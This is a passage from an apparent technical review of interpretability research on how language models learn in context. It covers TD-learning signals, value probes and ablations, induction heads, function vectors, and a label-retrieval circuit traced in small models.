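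These results rule out a lookup that relies on one best episode. Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama is doing TD learning, but the experiment did not test other forms of retrieval. For example, a network could search every past visit to the current square and copy the action that led to the goal soonest. This would require no bootstrapping and would work from any starting square that earlier episodes had passed through. The comparison models in the two reward tasks also do not include one that learns by averaging the total reward that followed each action. Such a model would take later rewards into account without bootstrapping.

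### A graph without rewards

The third task has no rewards. Demircan and colleagues built a graph of 15 nodes in three communities of five, with many links inside each community and few between them. They named each node with a random common word and showed Llama the words visited on a random walk of 401 steps. Llama had to predict the next word. Every node has four neighbours and the walk chooses among them at random, so even perfect knowledge of the graph gives only 25% accuracy. Llama reached 24.3%.

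TD learning can still apply here, because it can learn where a walk will go as well as how much reward it will earn. The successor representation describes each state by how often the agent can expect to visit every state from there, with later visits discounted:

$$M(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{1}(s_t=s')\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

If a corridor leads from A to B to C and then ends, and the discount is 0.9, the successor representation's row for A contains 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. The same row of a transition matrix, which gives only the probability of each next state, contains 1 for B and 0 for the others. The successor representation therefore contains information about states several steps away. Multiplying each entry in a row by the reward in the corresponding state and adding the results gives the value of the starting state.

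An agent can learn the successor representation with a TD update in which a vector takes the place of the reward:

$$\delta=\mathbf{1}_{s_t}+\gamma M(s_{t+1},:)-M(s_t,:)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_{s_t}$ is the one-hot vector for the current state, so the newer estimate is the current visit plus the discounted prediction from the next state.

Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with a model that learns the successor representation this way and with one that only counts transitions. The features' maximum correlation was 0.62 with the successor representation and 0.49 with the transition matrix. The gap was much larger for the error signals, with correlations of 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for the counting model's surprise at each step. A similarity measure that compares whole sets of activations instead of single features gave the same ordering.

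Part of this gap could have a simpler cause. In each row of the successor representation, the current node has the largest entry because the sum includes the current visit. In the transition matrix that entry is zero, because the walk never stays at the same node. A feature that only encodes the last word would therefore correlate with the successor representation and not with the transition matrix. The TD error also contains a 1 for the current node, which the predictions only gradually cancel out, while the surprise signal has no such term.

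Llama's activations encode more than the current word. When Demircan and colleagues projected them onto two dimensions, the three communities gradually appeared over the layers. From about layer 20, a linear probe could also identify the bottleneck nodes, which link one community to another, although predicting the next word doesn't require this information. They tested the probe on runs with new node names, so it could not have relied on particular words.

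This knowledge of the whole graph could have come from TD learning, but it could also have come from counting. If $T$ is the transition matrix, the successor representation is

$$M=I+\gamma T+\gamma^2T^2+\dots$$

so a network could count transitions and then combine them over several steps. It could also average directly over the words that followed each earlier visit. Either method would produce the successor representation without a TD error.

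Ablation gave mixed results. Demircan and colleagues switched off the feature that best matched the TD error, which was in layer 64, and accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%. The communities became distorted in the next layer. The correlation with the TD error recovered within a few layers, but later features still matched the successor representation less well, which is odd if later layers build the representation from the error. Demircan and colleagues report no control ablation for this task, so the autoencoder's inexact reconstruction may explain some of the lost accuracy.

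### Other models and the missing circuit

Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the behavioural and correlational analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The grid and graph results closely matched those for Llama. In the two-step task, neither model did as well as Llama, and Q-learning described their choices less accurately, but their features correlated with TD errors about as strongly as Llama's. A model can apparently contain a TD-like feature without making good use of it, so the ablations, which the paper shows only for Llama, are more important than the correlations.

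It is also unclear whether Llama has one TD signal or several unrelated ones. Demircan and colleagues trained new autoencoders for each task, and the best features they chose for each came from different layers. They list this as a limitation and suggest training autoencoders on a wide range of reinforcement-learning tasks. Finding a feature that also tracked the TD error in tasks it was not chosen from would be much better evidence of a general mechanism.

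A larger gap is that nobody has traced how Llama would compute the TD error. A circuit for TD learning would need to find the value estimates for the old and new states and combine them with the reward. Demircan and colleagues leave this open and ask whether induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier occurrence of a token, could produce the signals.

The comparison with small RL transformers is also loose. Each layer of the network that Wang and colleagues built performs one TD update over the entire context, whereas the Q-learning model that Demircan and colleagues compared with Llama updates once for each new step of experience. Llama could produce the same numbers by redoing all the updates at every token, or by storing value estimates at earlier tokens and reading them later. The correlations do not distinguish these possibilities, and only the first would resemble Wang and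 colleagues' network.

### Attention heads that respond to reward

A language model can learn from rewards in its prompt only if its attention heads carry information about those rewards to the place where it chooses its next output. *Reward Is Enough* provides some evidence about this step from experiments in which a model attempts a task many times, and each new prompt contains the earlier attempts and their numerical rewards.

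In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini tried to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended, given only their titles. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording each attempt contained. After 200 attempts the score reached 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts scored 0.44. The model had never seen these abstracts, so it must have used the rewards to find better wording.

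*Reward Is Enough* examined how Qwen3-32B processes the rewards in a creative-writing task. Each of 100 prompts contained five earlier responses, each randomly assigned a reward of 1 or 10. The analysis measured each head's attention to a response, subtracted the head's attention to that response when every reward was 1, and correlated the difference with the reward. Because the rewards were random, the quality of the writing could not explain a correlation.

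Of the 2,048 heads in the last 32 layers, 597 had a statistically significant correlation, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of these, 249 attended more to responses with high rewards and 348 to responses with low rewards. The earliest layers examined had about 30 significant heads each, while the last six had about 12 each.

The correlations may be weak, because with 500 observations per head even a correlation of about 0.09 is statistically significant. The analysis is also purely correlational. It did not switch off any heads or look for value estimates or TD errors. A network could use what these heads collect to compute TD errors, but it could also use it to copy from attempts with high rewards and avoid those with low ones. The heads therefore fit the retrieval account at least as well as the TD account.

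### Value as the chance of a correct answer

Xu and colleagues looked for value signals while language models answered questions, most of them about mathematics. They treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, so the value of a state is the model's chance of ending up with a correct answer if it continues from there:

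$$V(s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_T)\mid s_t\right]$$

This differs from the value of a state in a task described in the prompt. In the grid task, a square next to the goal has a high value for the agent even if Llama is unlikely to predict the agent's next move correctly. Xu and colleagues measure something closer to confidence, which a model could acquire during training and use on a new question without learning anything from rewards in its input.

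They justify the search with a result from reinforcement learning. In an idealised setting with a temperature $\tau$, the best policy satisfies

$$\log\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\tau}$$

so a model that chooses well must in some sense encode information about value. They present this as motivation and not as proof. The formula in fact says nothing about $V$ on its own, because adding the same number to $V$ and to every $Q$ in a state leaves the policy unchanged. A model could know which next step is best without knowing whether it is likely to succeed.

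The value probe reads the residual stream at one layer. TD training pushes its prediction at each token towards its prediction at the next token, and its last prediction towards the actual result. Xu and colleagues then removed the inputs with the smallest weights. The probe predicted correctness about as well with fewer than 1% of the inputs as with all of them. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", although each is a single coordinate of the residual stream.

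The probe predicts more accurately at the end of the model's answer than before the answer starts. Before the answer, its average score was 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. This score is the probability that the probe ranks a question the model gets right above one it gets wrong, so guessing would give 0.5. At the end of the answer, the score was mostly above 0.8. Question length alone scored 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe's early predictions on both sets, so much of the early signal may reflect how hard a question looks.

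Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict changes in value. They split each answer into paragraphs and estimated the chance of success after each one by having the model finish the answer several times. The TD error of a paragraph is the change in this chance, apart from a negligible discount. It is positive when the paragraph contains a key insight and negative when it contains a mistake. They call the coordinates the probe relies on most "dopamine neurons", after the brain cells that signal errors in predicted reward.

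One of these coordinates, number 1,517 in layer 5, rose sharply in the example answers when the model found a crucial step and fell when it made an error. The average result is weaker. Over all layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, the mean correlation between the probe's predictions and the TD errors was 0.28 for paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3, and 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1.

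Xu and colleagues had models generate four options at each paragraph and kept the one that the probe scored highest. Average accuracy over three models on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random. The activations therefore contain information about progress towards a correct answer. In TD learning, however, the error changes a value estimate that the learner will use again, and Xu and colleagues do not show that a similar update happens inside the model.

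### Removing the value coordinates

To test whether a model uses these coordinates, Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of them to zero in one layer at a time. The model was Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, which solves 75.2% of MATH500 when intact. They compared the damage with that from several other ways of choosing 1% of the coordinates:

| Layer | Value probe | Random | Next-token probe | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
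| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

In the random control, removing 1% of the model's coordinates did little harm. The next-token probe had the same design and selection procedure as the value probe, but it learned to predict text instead of success. Removing the coordinates it selected made no difference, so the selection procedure alone does not explain the damage. Wanda, a standard method for deciding which parts of a network matter based on the sizes of weights and activations, also found coordinates in layer 3 whose removal harmed the model.

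Xu and colleagues also checked whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Removing the layer-2 coordinates lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, rising from 42.6% to 46.2% on one and falling from 27.2% to 24.2% on the other. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the coordinates are related to reward.

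Answer length is another possible explanation. A small disturbance at each token can build up over the hundreds of tokens in a mathematics answer, whereas a factual answer may be only a few words. The factual tests also covered only layer 2, where the damage to mathematics was the mildest of the four layers. The 1.2% accuracy at layer 5 looks more like the result of breaking the model than of removing only its estimate of success.

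Xu and colleagues warn that the coordinates they selected may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, which are common in language models. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) found that last-layer coordinates with extreme values for most inputs help models predict frequent words. Setting such a coordinate to zero could badly damage a model's performance without providing any evidence about value.

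In further controls, Xu and colleagues removed the layer 2 coordinates that four established methods identify as unusually large or influential. Accuracy on MATH500 changed by two points or less with three of the methods and fell by 9.4 points with the fourth, while removing the value coordinates lowered it by 38.2 points. Large activations therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole effect in layer 2, but there are no such results for the other layers.

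A more direct test would remove random coordinates whose activations are as large as those of the value coordinates. *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (Fujisawa and Kondo) shows why this control matters. It examines features that distinguish a mathematics model trained by reinforcement learning from its base model. The features appeared reliably across training seeds, but removing them had no detectable task-specific effect compared with removing random features of matched magnitude.

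Xu and colleagues call their ablation results preliminary and note that probes trained on different answer sets might select different coordinates. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results, but do not report what it found.

The model in the ablation experiments, like several of the others, had been trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, so its value signal may not come from pretraining. To check, Xu and colleagues trained value probes on the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two models that different teams had made from it with reinforcement learning. The top 1% of coordinates in the base model overlapped by roughly 45% with the top 1% in each of the other two, while random sets would overlap by about 1%.

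This suggests that some of the signal comes from pretraining on text. But the overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because coordinates with very large activations would probably stay in the same place during later training anyway. Xu and colleagues did not repeat the ablation on the base model, so we don't know whether that model depends on these coordinates in the same way.

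## Induction heads, task vectors and function vectors in language models

Most explanations of in-context learning in language models involve no values or errors. Some attribute the learning to induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the prompt, and others to function-vector heads, whose outputs add up to a vector that makes the model perform a particular task. Researchers at first thought induction heads were mostly responsible, but later experiments suggest that function-vector heads matter more when the prompt is made of worked examples.

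### How two heads complete a pattern

An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, illustrates this with the sequence A B C A B. The natural continuation is C, because C followed B the first time. A single head has trouble finding C because the obvious match for the last token, B, is the earlier B, and copying from there would give B again.

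The earlier head, called a previous-token head, gets round this problem. At every position it attends to the token just before and adds a copy of that token's identity to the residual stream:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | A | B | C | A |
| Matches the query "B" at position 5 | no | no | yes | no | no |

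In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 forms its query from the current token, B, and compares it with what the previous-token head added at each position. It finds a match only at position 3 and copies the token there, which raises the probability of C. Neither head stores anything specific to B or C, so the circuit also works on sequences that never occurred in training. This is the simplest form of retrieval, since the answer comes from one place in the context and the network keeps no estimate that it could improve.

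Elhage and colleagues found this circuit in two-layer models in 2021. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, and measured in-context learning as the difference in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text.

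Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, this difference jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of loss) during a short period early in training, just as induction heads formed. One-layer models cannot form induction heads, and they showed no such jump. When the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could include information about the previous token, one-layer models improved too. In small models without feed-forward blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

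The evidence for large models was only correlational, because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for them. They note that other circuits spanning several layers might form in the same window of training. In a 13-billion-parameter model, they found heads that passed the random-token test and matched more abstract patterns. One of them processed lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct category. Olsson and colleagues suggested that such heads match similar meanings as well as identical tokens.

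Later work has partly explained why training produces the circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a modified two-layer transformer on a minimal task. It proves that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weights, and finds that only three of those dimensions account for the induction head. The time until the head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

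### Extracting a task vector

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow". An induction head could not copy this answer, because the word does not appear in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that the model's earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector, which its later layers use to process the query.

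To separate the stages, they ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the hidden state at the final arrow in a middle layer as the task vector. Using a dummy query ensured that this vector contained nothing about corn. They then ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the hidden state at the arrow with the task vector. The later layers now had access to the query and the task vector but not to the examples.

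Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of an ordinary prompt with examples. With neither the vector nor the examples, accuracy was 10–20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted task vectors into prompts whose examples showed a different task. When the examples called for the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time. The later layers therefore seem to rely mainly on the vector even when they could attend to the examples. All the tasks were simple and had one-token answers, so longer or more complex tasks may need more than one vector.

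### Computing a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the task information. For antonyms, they ran the model on many prompts with examples like "hot → cold", and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed a consistent rule and the model had less reason to give the correct antonym. Finally, they replaced one head's output on a shuffled prompt with its average from the intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose:

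$$\mathrm{CIE}(a)=f(\tilde p \mid a:=\bar a^{\,t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$, and $\bar a^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $a$ on task $t$. Averaging this causal indirect effect over prompts and tasks gives each head a score. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of highest-scoring heads:

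$$v_t=\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a^{\,t}$$

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 448 attention heads, Todd and colleagues used ten heads. Adding the resulting vectors to the residual stream on prompts with no examples raised average accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the model can answer correctly from ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence began to define a word, GPT-J produced the word's antonym 55.2% of the time with the antonym vector and 1.5% without it.

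A task vector is the complete hidden state at one position, and it replaces the hidden state in another run. It therefore includes whatever else was in the residual stream, such as traces of the dummy query. A function vector contains only the outputs of selected heads, averaged over many prompts, and researchers add it to the existing hidden state. Unlike a task vector, it also shows which heads matter. Averaging seems to help with both kinds of vector. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that the mean of many task vectors works better than one from a single prompt.

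### Which heads matter for learning from examples

By 2024, induction heads and function vectors were both well-supported explanations of in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to the correct token in a repeated random sequence, and a function-vector score, based on its causal effect, following Todd and colleagues' method. They labelled the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively.

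Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. They did not overlap in seven models, and the overlap was 5–15% in the other five. But the two scores are related. A typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing heads with high induction scores can therefore remove function-vector heads by accident.

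Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this with "ablation with exclusion". When they removed induction heads, they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They removed 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They then tested each model with ten-example prompts on 19 tasks, none of which they had used to choose the function-vector heads.

Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The gap between function-vector heads and induction heads grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two mattered about equally. Without the exclusion rule, removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads, which probably explains why earlier ablation studies found induction heads important.

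The choice of measure also explains some of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. When Yin and Steinhardt measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, removing induction heads worsened performance on this measure more than removing function-vector heads did in models with over 345 million parameters. Induction heads thus help models predict repeated text, which contributes a lot to average loss but little to accuracy on worked examples.

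The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on answers to example prompts but selected induction heads for their attention to random tokens. The exclusion rule also leaves intact any head with both roles. So the results show that large models can do without heads that only copy tokens, but function-vector heads might still use some form of matching.

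### Heads that change roles during training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight checkpoints from the training of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Accuracy on example prompts started to rise when the induction heads appeared, well before there were strong function-vector heads, and kept improving gradually. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

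One explanation is that models learn copying first because it is easier, then replace it with something better. This fits the one-way change, although some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. Alternatively, a function-vector head might combine induction with another mechanism, and its induction score might fall only because its attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. They suggest testing the first explanation directly by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

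How much a model relies on each kind of head also depends on how it was built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens. One was a standard 3-billion-parameter transformer, one started shallow and grew by duplicating its layers, and one passed its input through the same block of layers twice. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced accuracy on prompts containing examples more in the grown and looped models than in the standard one, though function-vector heads remained important. In the grown model, most strong induction heads descended from heads that had shown induction behaviour when the network was shallow.

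*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) separates function-vector heads into writers, which support the correct answer, and cancellers, which work against it. Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every combination of two rule families and three Pythia models.

### Induction over roles and whole words

After the examples "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", the sequence "tiger bread" should continue with "tiger". An ordinary induction head would not find this answer, because "bread" has not appeared before. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested such problems on Llama 3 70B, the model in which Demircan and colleagues found TD-like features. The problems used randomly chosen tokens and followed one of two rules, ABA or ABB. Llama solved 95% of them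 after two examples.

They traced the model's answer to three groups of attention heads. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one with its role, A or B. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last item of each earlier example and predict the role of the next token. In later layers, retrieval heads find the token with the predicted role in the current example and copy it.

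Yang, Campbell and colleagues tested this account by patching activations between prompts in which the same token played different roles, and the answers changed as predicted. Removing the heads with the largest effects quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero, whereas removing other heads from the same layers had little effect until nearly all the heads were gone. The heads' outputs also contained some information about the particular tokens, so the roles were not perfectly abstract.

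Across all heads, symbolic induction scores correlated only 0.13 with ordinary induction scores but 0.82 with function-vector scores. In this task, at least, the heads that produce the function vector seem to perform induction over roles. This relationship may be less general than the 0.82 correlation suggests, because the researchers calculated both sets of scores behind it on the same ABA and ABB problems.

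Other heads copy the meaning of a whole word. A language model may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", and an ordinary induction head copies one piece at a time. To find heads that copy the whole word's meaning, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, patched each head's output just before a repeated word and measured whether the probability of the word's second piece rose. The heads that raised it most, which they call concept induction heads, tend to attend to the last piece of a word, where models usually store its meaning.

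In Llama 2 7B, removing concept induction heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect its ability to copy nonsense. Removing token induction heads stopped the model from copying nonsense without impairing the tasks that depend on meaning. Without these heads, the model also paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied word for word.

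Feucht and colleagues then used translation to separate concept heads from function-vector heads. They took the outputs of concept heads while the model was translating "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while it was translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model answered with the Chinese word for "child". When they moved the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt to a German–Russian one, the model kept the meaning of the German word but answered in English. Concept heads therefore supply the meaning, and function-vector heads determine what the model does with it. The separation is incomplete, because in each of the two Llama models they studied, one head scored highest for both roles.

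These results make the retrieval account more plausible than Yin and Steinhardt's ablations alone would suggest. Large models can learn from examples without the heads that match identical tokens, but they still have heads that match roles and copy meanings, as Olsson and colleagues suspected in 2022.

### Recognising a task and learning a new mapping

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative". The model must identify these two words as the possible answers and select the one that fits the last review. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the first ability task recognition and the second task learning. They score a head for task recognition by how strongly its output points towards the label words as a group, and for task learning by how far it favours the correct label over the others.

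In Llama 3 8B, removing the top 3% of task-recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top task-learning heads lowered this share by only about 10% but lowered accuracy by about 30%, so the model still gave valid labels but often the wrong ones. Induction heads overlapped mainly with the task-recognition heads, and removing them had a similar effect. This makes sense if induction heads attend to all the earlier labels and make those words more likely, while other heads determine which one the model outputs.

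The two groups of heads also had different effects when Yang, Cho and Inoue added each group's outputs to prompts without examples. Task-recognition heads restored most of the lost accuracy in classification. Task-learning heads helped more with writing film reviews with a given sentiment, a task that has no fixed list of answers.

Task recognition in this sense means finding the possible answers, which a model can do even if the labels are new. Whether the model has seen the task before is a separate question, which Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) studied in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences such as rolls of biased dice. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of dice, and the network had to predict the next roll without being told which die it was.

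For familiar dice, the hidden state was a weighted mixture of task vectors, one for each die. As the rolls accumulated, the weights approximated the Bayesian probability that each die had produced them. For a new die, the network could instead use the frequencies of the rolls in its context, which it represented in a nearly orthogonal set of directions. This ability to learn a new task, rather than select a known one, emerged only when the training tasks were diverse enough. Yan and colleagues also found that task representations in 12 pretrained language models are concentrated in the middle layers, but this does not show that those models separate the two abilities in the same way.

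### Does a function vector summarise examples or select an ability?

Hendel and colleagues describe a task vector as a compressed training set, which suggests the model has learned a rule from the examples and stored it in the vector. Todd and colleagues compare a function vector to a reference in a computer program, which calls a procedure stored elsewhere. On this view, the examples only help the model select a task it can already do.

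For tasks like antonyms, selection is the better description. A vector made from a few dozen word pairs can make the model produce opposites for words outside those pairs, and these opposites must come from the model's weights. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when researchers add them in late layers, which suggests that the layers after that point have to carry out the task. When Hendel and colleagues decoded a French-to-English task vector into its most likely words, "English" was among them, although the prompt did not contain that word.

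Evidence also suggests that the vector is built from the individual examples. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked attention so that the last token could use only one example at a time, and extracted a separate function vector for each. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the vector from the full prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and restored most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. When some examples fitted more than one rule, the heads attended more to the unambiguous ones. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples.

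However, selection would also produce a weighted sum if each example added evidence for one of the tasks the model learned in training. A better test is a task that the model is unlikely to have learned already. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses off-by-one addition, in which 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. After 16 examples, the model answered 86% of new sums according to this rule. When the researchers removed six attention heads, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Each of the six heads contributed a different part of a function that adds one.

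The model had evidently inferred a new task from the examples by combining two operations it already knew, addition and adding one. Arbitrary labels like "foo" and "bar" are a harder case, because no stored ability links them to complaints or compliments.

Learning from reward is closer to this harder case. In a grid with a hidden goal, the weights may contain a good search strategy but cannot contain the goal's position. A function vector could select the strategy, but the network would still have to retrieve the goal's position from its history or calculate values that lead to it. Finding a function vector in a reinforcement-learning task would therefore not show how the network learns which actions earn reward.

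The examples in these experiments also show the model correct answers, whereas a reinforcement-learning history contains both good and poor actions. A head that only added up past actions would reproduce the mistakes, so it would need to use the rewards to decide which actions to favour. A fair comparison between language models and RL transformers needs tasks whose answers cannot already be in the weights, such as arbitrary labels for language models and randomly placed goals for RL transformers.

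## A retrieval circuit traced from examples to answer in three language models

Gao and Gao make the strongest case that language models learn arbitrary labels by retrieval. They traced how three small models (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) get from labelled examples to an answer, and tested each step by changing it. Most of their prompts list up to twelve short sentences, each followed by an arrow and an arbitrary label, and end with a new sentence and an arrow.

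The main measure is the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. At a margin of 2 nats, the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other label.

### From the examples to the answer

Suppose compliments have the label "foo", complaints have the label "bar", and the prompt ends with a new complaint. In Qwen, these groups of attention heads do most of the work:

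| Job | Position | Layers | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated labels | Label tokens | 1–9 | 16 |
| Write the sentence's class | Label tokens | 10–23 | about 20 |
| Encode the new sentence's class | Final arrow | 22–23 | 2 |
| Copy the matching labels | Final arrow | mostly 21–29 | about 90 |
| Oppose the most recent label | Final arrow | 22–34 | 24 |

Each label token starts out with only the label's identity. Writer heads then attend from the label back to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the residual stream at the label token. Later heads use the class as a key, which determines which queries the token matches. When a query matches, the head copies the label's identity as the value.

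At the final arrow, two heads encode the class of the new sentence. Reader heads compare this class with the keys, attend to the labels that followed complaints, and copy "bar". They work like induction heads, but match the class of a sentence instead of a specific token.

To separate the key from the value, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt and patched activations from the swapped prompt into the original run, for the eight readers that distinguished the classes most sharply. Patching the values lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, while patching the keys raised it by 0.56. They then kept the labels and replaced one sentence with one from the other class. In this test, patching the keys lowered the margin by 0.55 nats, and patching the values raised it by 0.10. Replacing the sentence with another of the same class changed the margin by only 0.08 nats, so the readers respond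 to the class rather than the particular sentence.

The model can only use classes that it already represents. Qwen never learned labels based on rules such as whether a word has an even number of letters, however many examples it saw. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class into the label tokens and the query by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. The model therefore learns from the prompt only which label goes with which existing class.

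### A formula for the readers' attention

Every reader divides its attention among all the positions up to the final arrow, including the first token of the prompt. Heads in many language models attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to copy, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. For one reader, the share of attention that falls on matching labels is

$$m=\frac{b\,n}{b\,n+(N-n)+c}$$

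Here $N$ is the number of labels in the examples, and $n is the number whose class matches the new sentence. A non-matching label has weight 1, and a matching label has weight $b$, the exponential of the gap between its attention score and that of a non-matching label. On the same scale, $c$ is the combined weight of the sink and all remaining tokens.

Algebraically, this is just the softmax with similar positions grouped together. The empirical claim is that $b$ and $c$ stay constant for each head as the number of matching labels changes.

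For a reader with $b$ = 9 and $c$ = 12, twelve examples in two classes give six matching labels and a share of 54 / (54 + 6 + 12) = 0.75. With six classes, only two labels match, and the share falls to 18 / (18 + 10 + 12) = 0.45. These constants are made up, but Gao and Gao measured similar shares in the sharpest readers, 0.6–0.8 with two classes and about 0.45 with six.

On twelve-example prompts, the fitted formula came within 0.1 of the measured share for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This is a fairly easy test, because each head has two adjustable constants and only four class counts to fit. Gao and Gao also ran a harder test, using the formula to predict the share on prompts with one example per class, which they had not used for fitting. The median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

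The formula failed on prompts with eighteen examples. Gao and Gao had set a target of a median error below 0.07, but the median errors were 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and more than 90% of the predictions were too high. If nine of the eighteen labels match, the formula predicts that the made-up reader above will put 81 / (81 + 9 + 12) = 0.79 of its attention on them. Real readers hardly increased their attention when more labels matched. One put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine.

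The sharpest readers' attention to the sink also stayed the same. For both shares to stay fixed as the matching labels go from six to nine, the sink's weight must grow by half relative to $b$, so the formula's constants are not constant. Gao and Gao cannot yet explain this. The readers still attend to matching labels in longer prompts, so the formula's failure is not evidence against retrieval. But the formula only describes prompts of about the length used to fit it.

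### The repeat signal

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that always copied a label after an arrow would usually be wrong. Qwen's lookup depends on whether any label in the prompt has appeared twice. With one example per class, Qwen gave the right label about 20% of the time, compared with 60–80% with two and 96% with six. It could still retrieve a label that appeared only once if other labels in the prompt repeated.

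Sixteen heads in the early layers attend from each label to earlier copies of the same label. Later heads average the result over all the label tokens and carry it to the final arrow, where it forms a single direction in the residual stream. This direction gates the readers by lowering their scores for the sink relative to the matching labels, so they attend more to those labels. When no label repeats, the sink takes most of the sharpest readers' attention, and they copy nothing useful.

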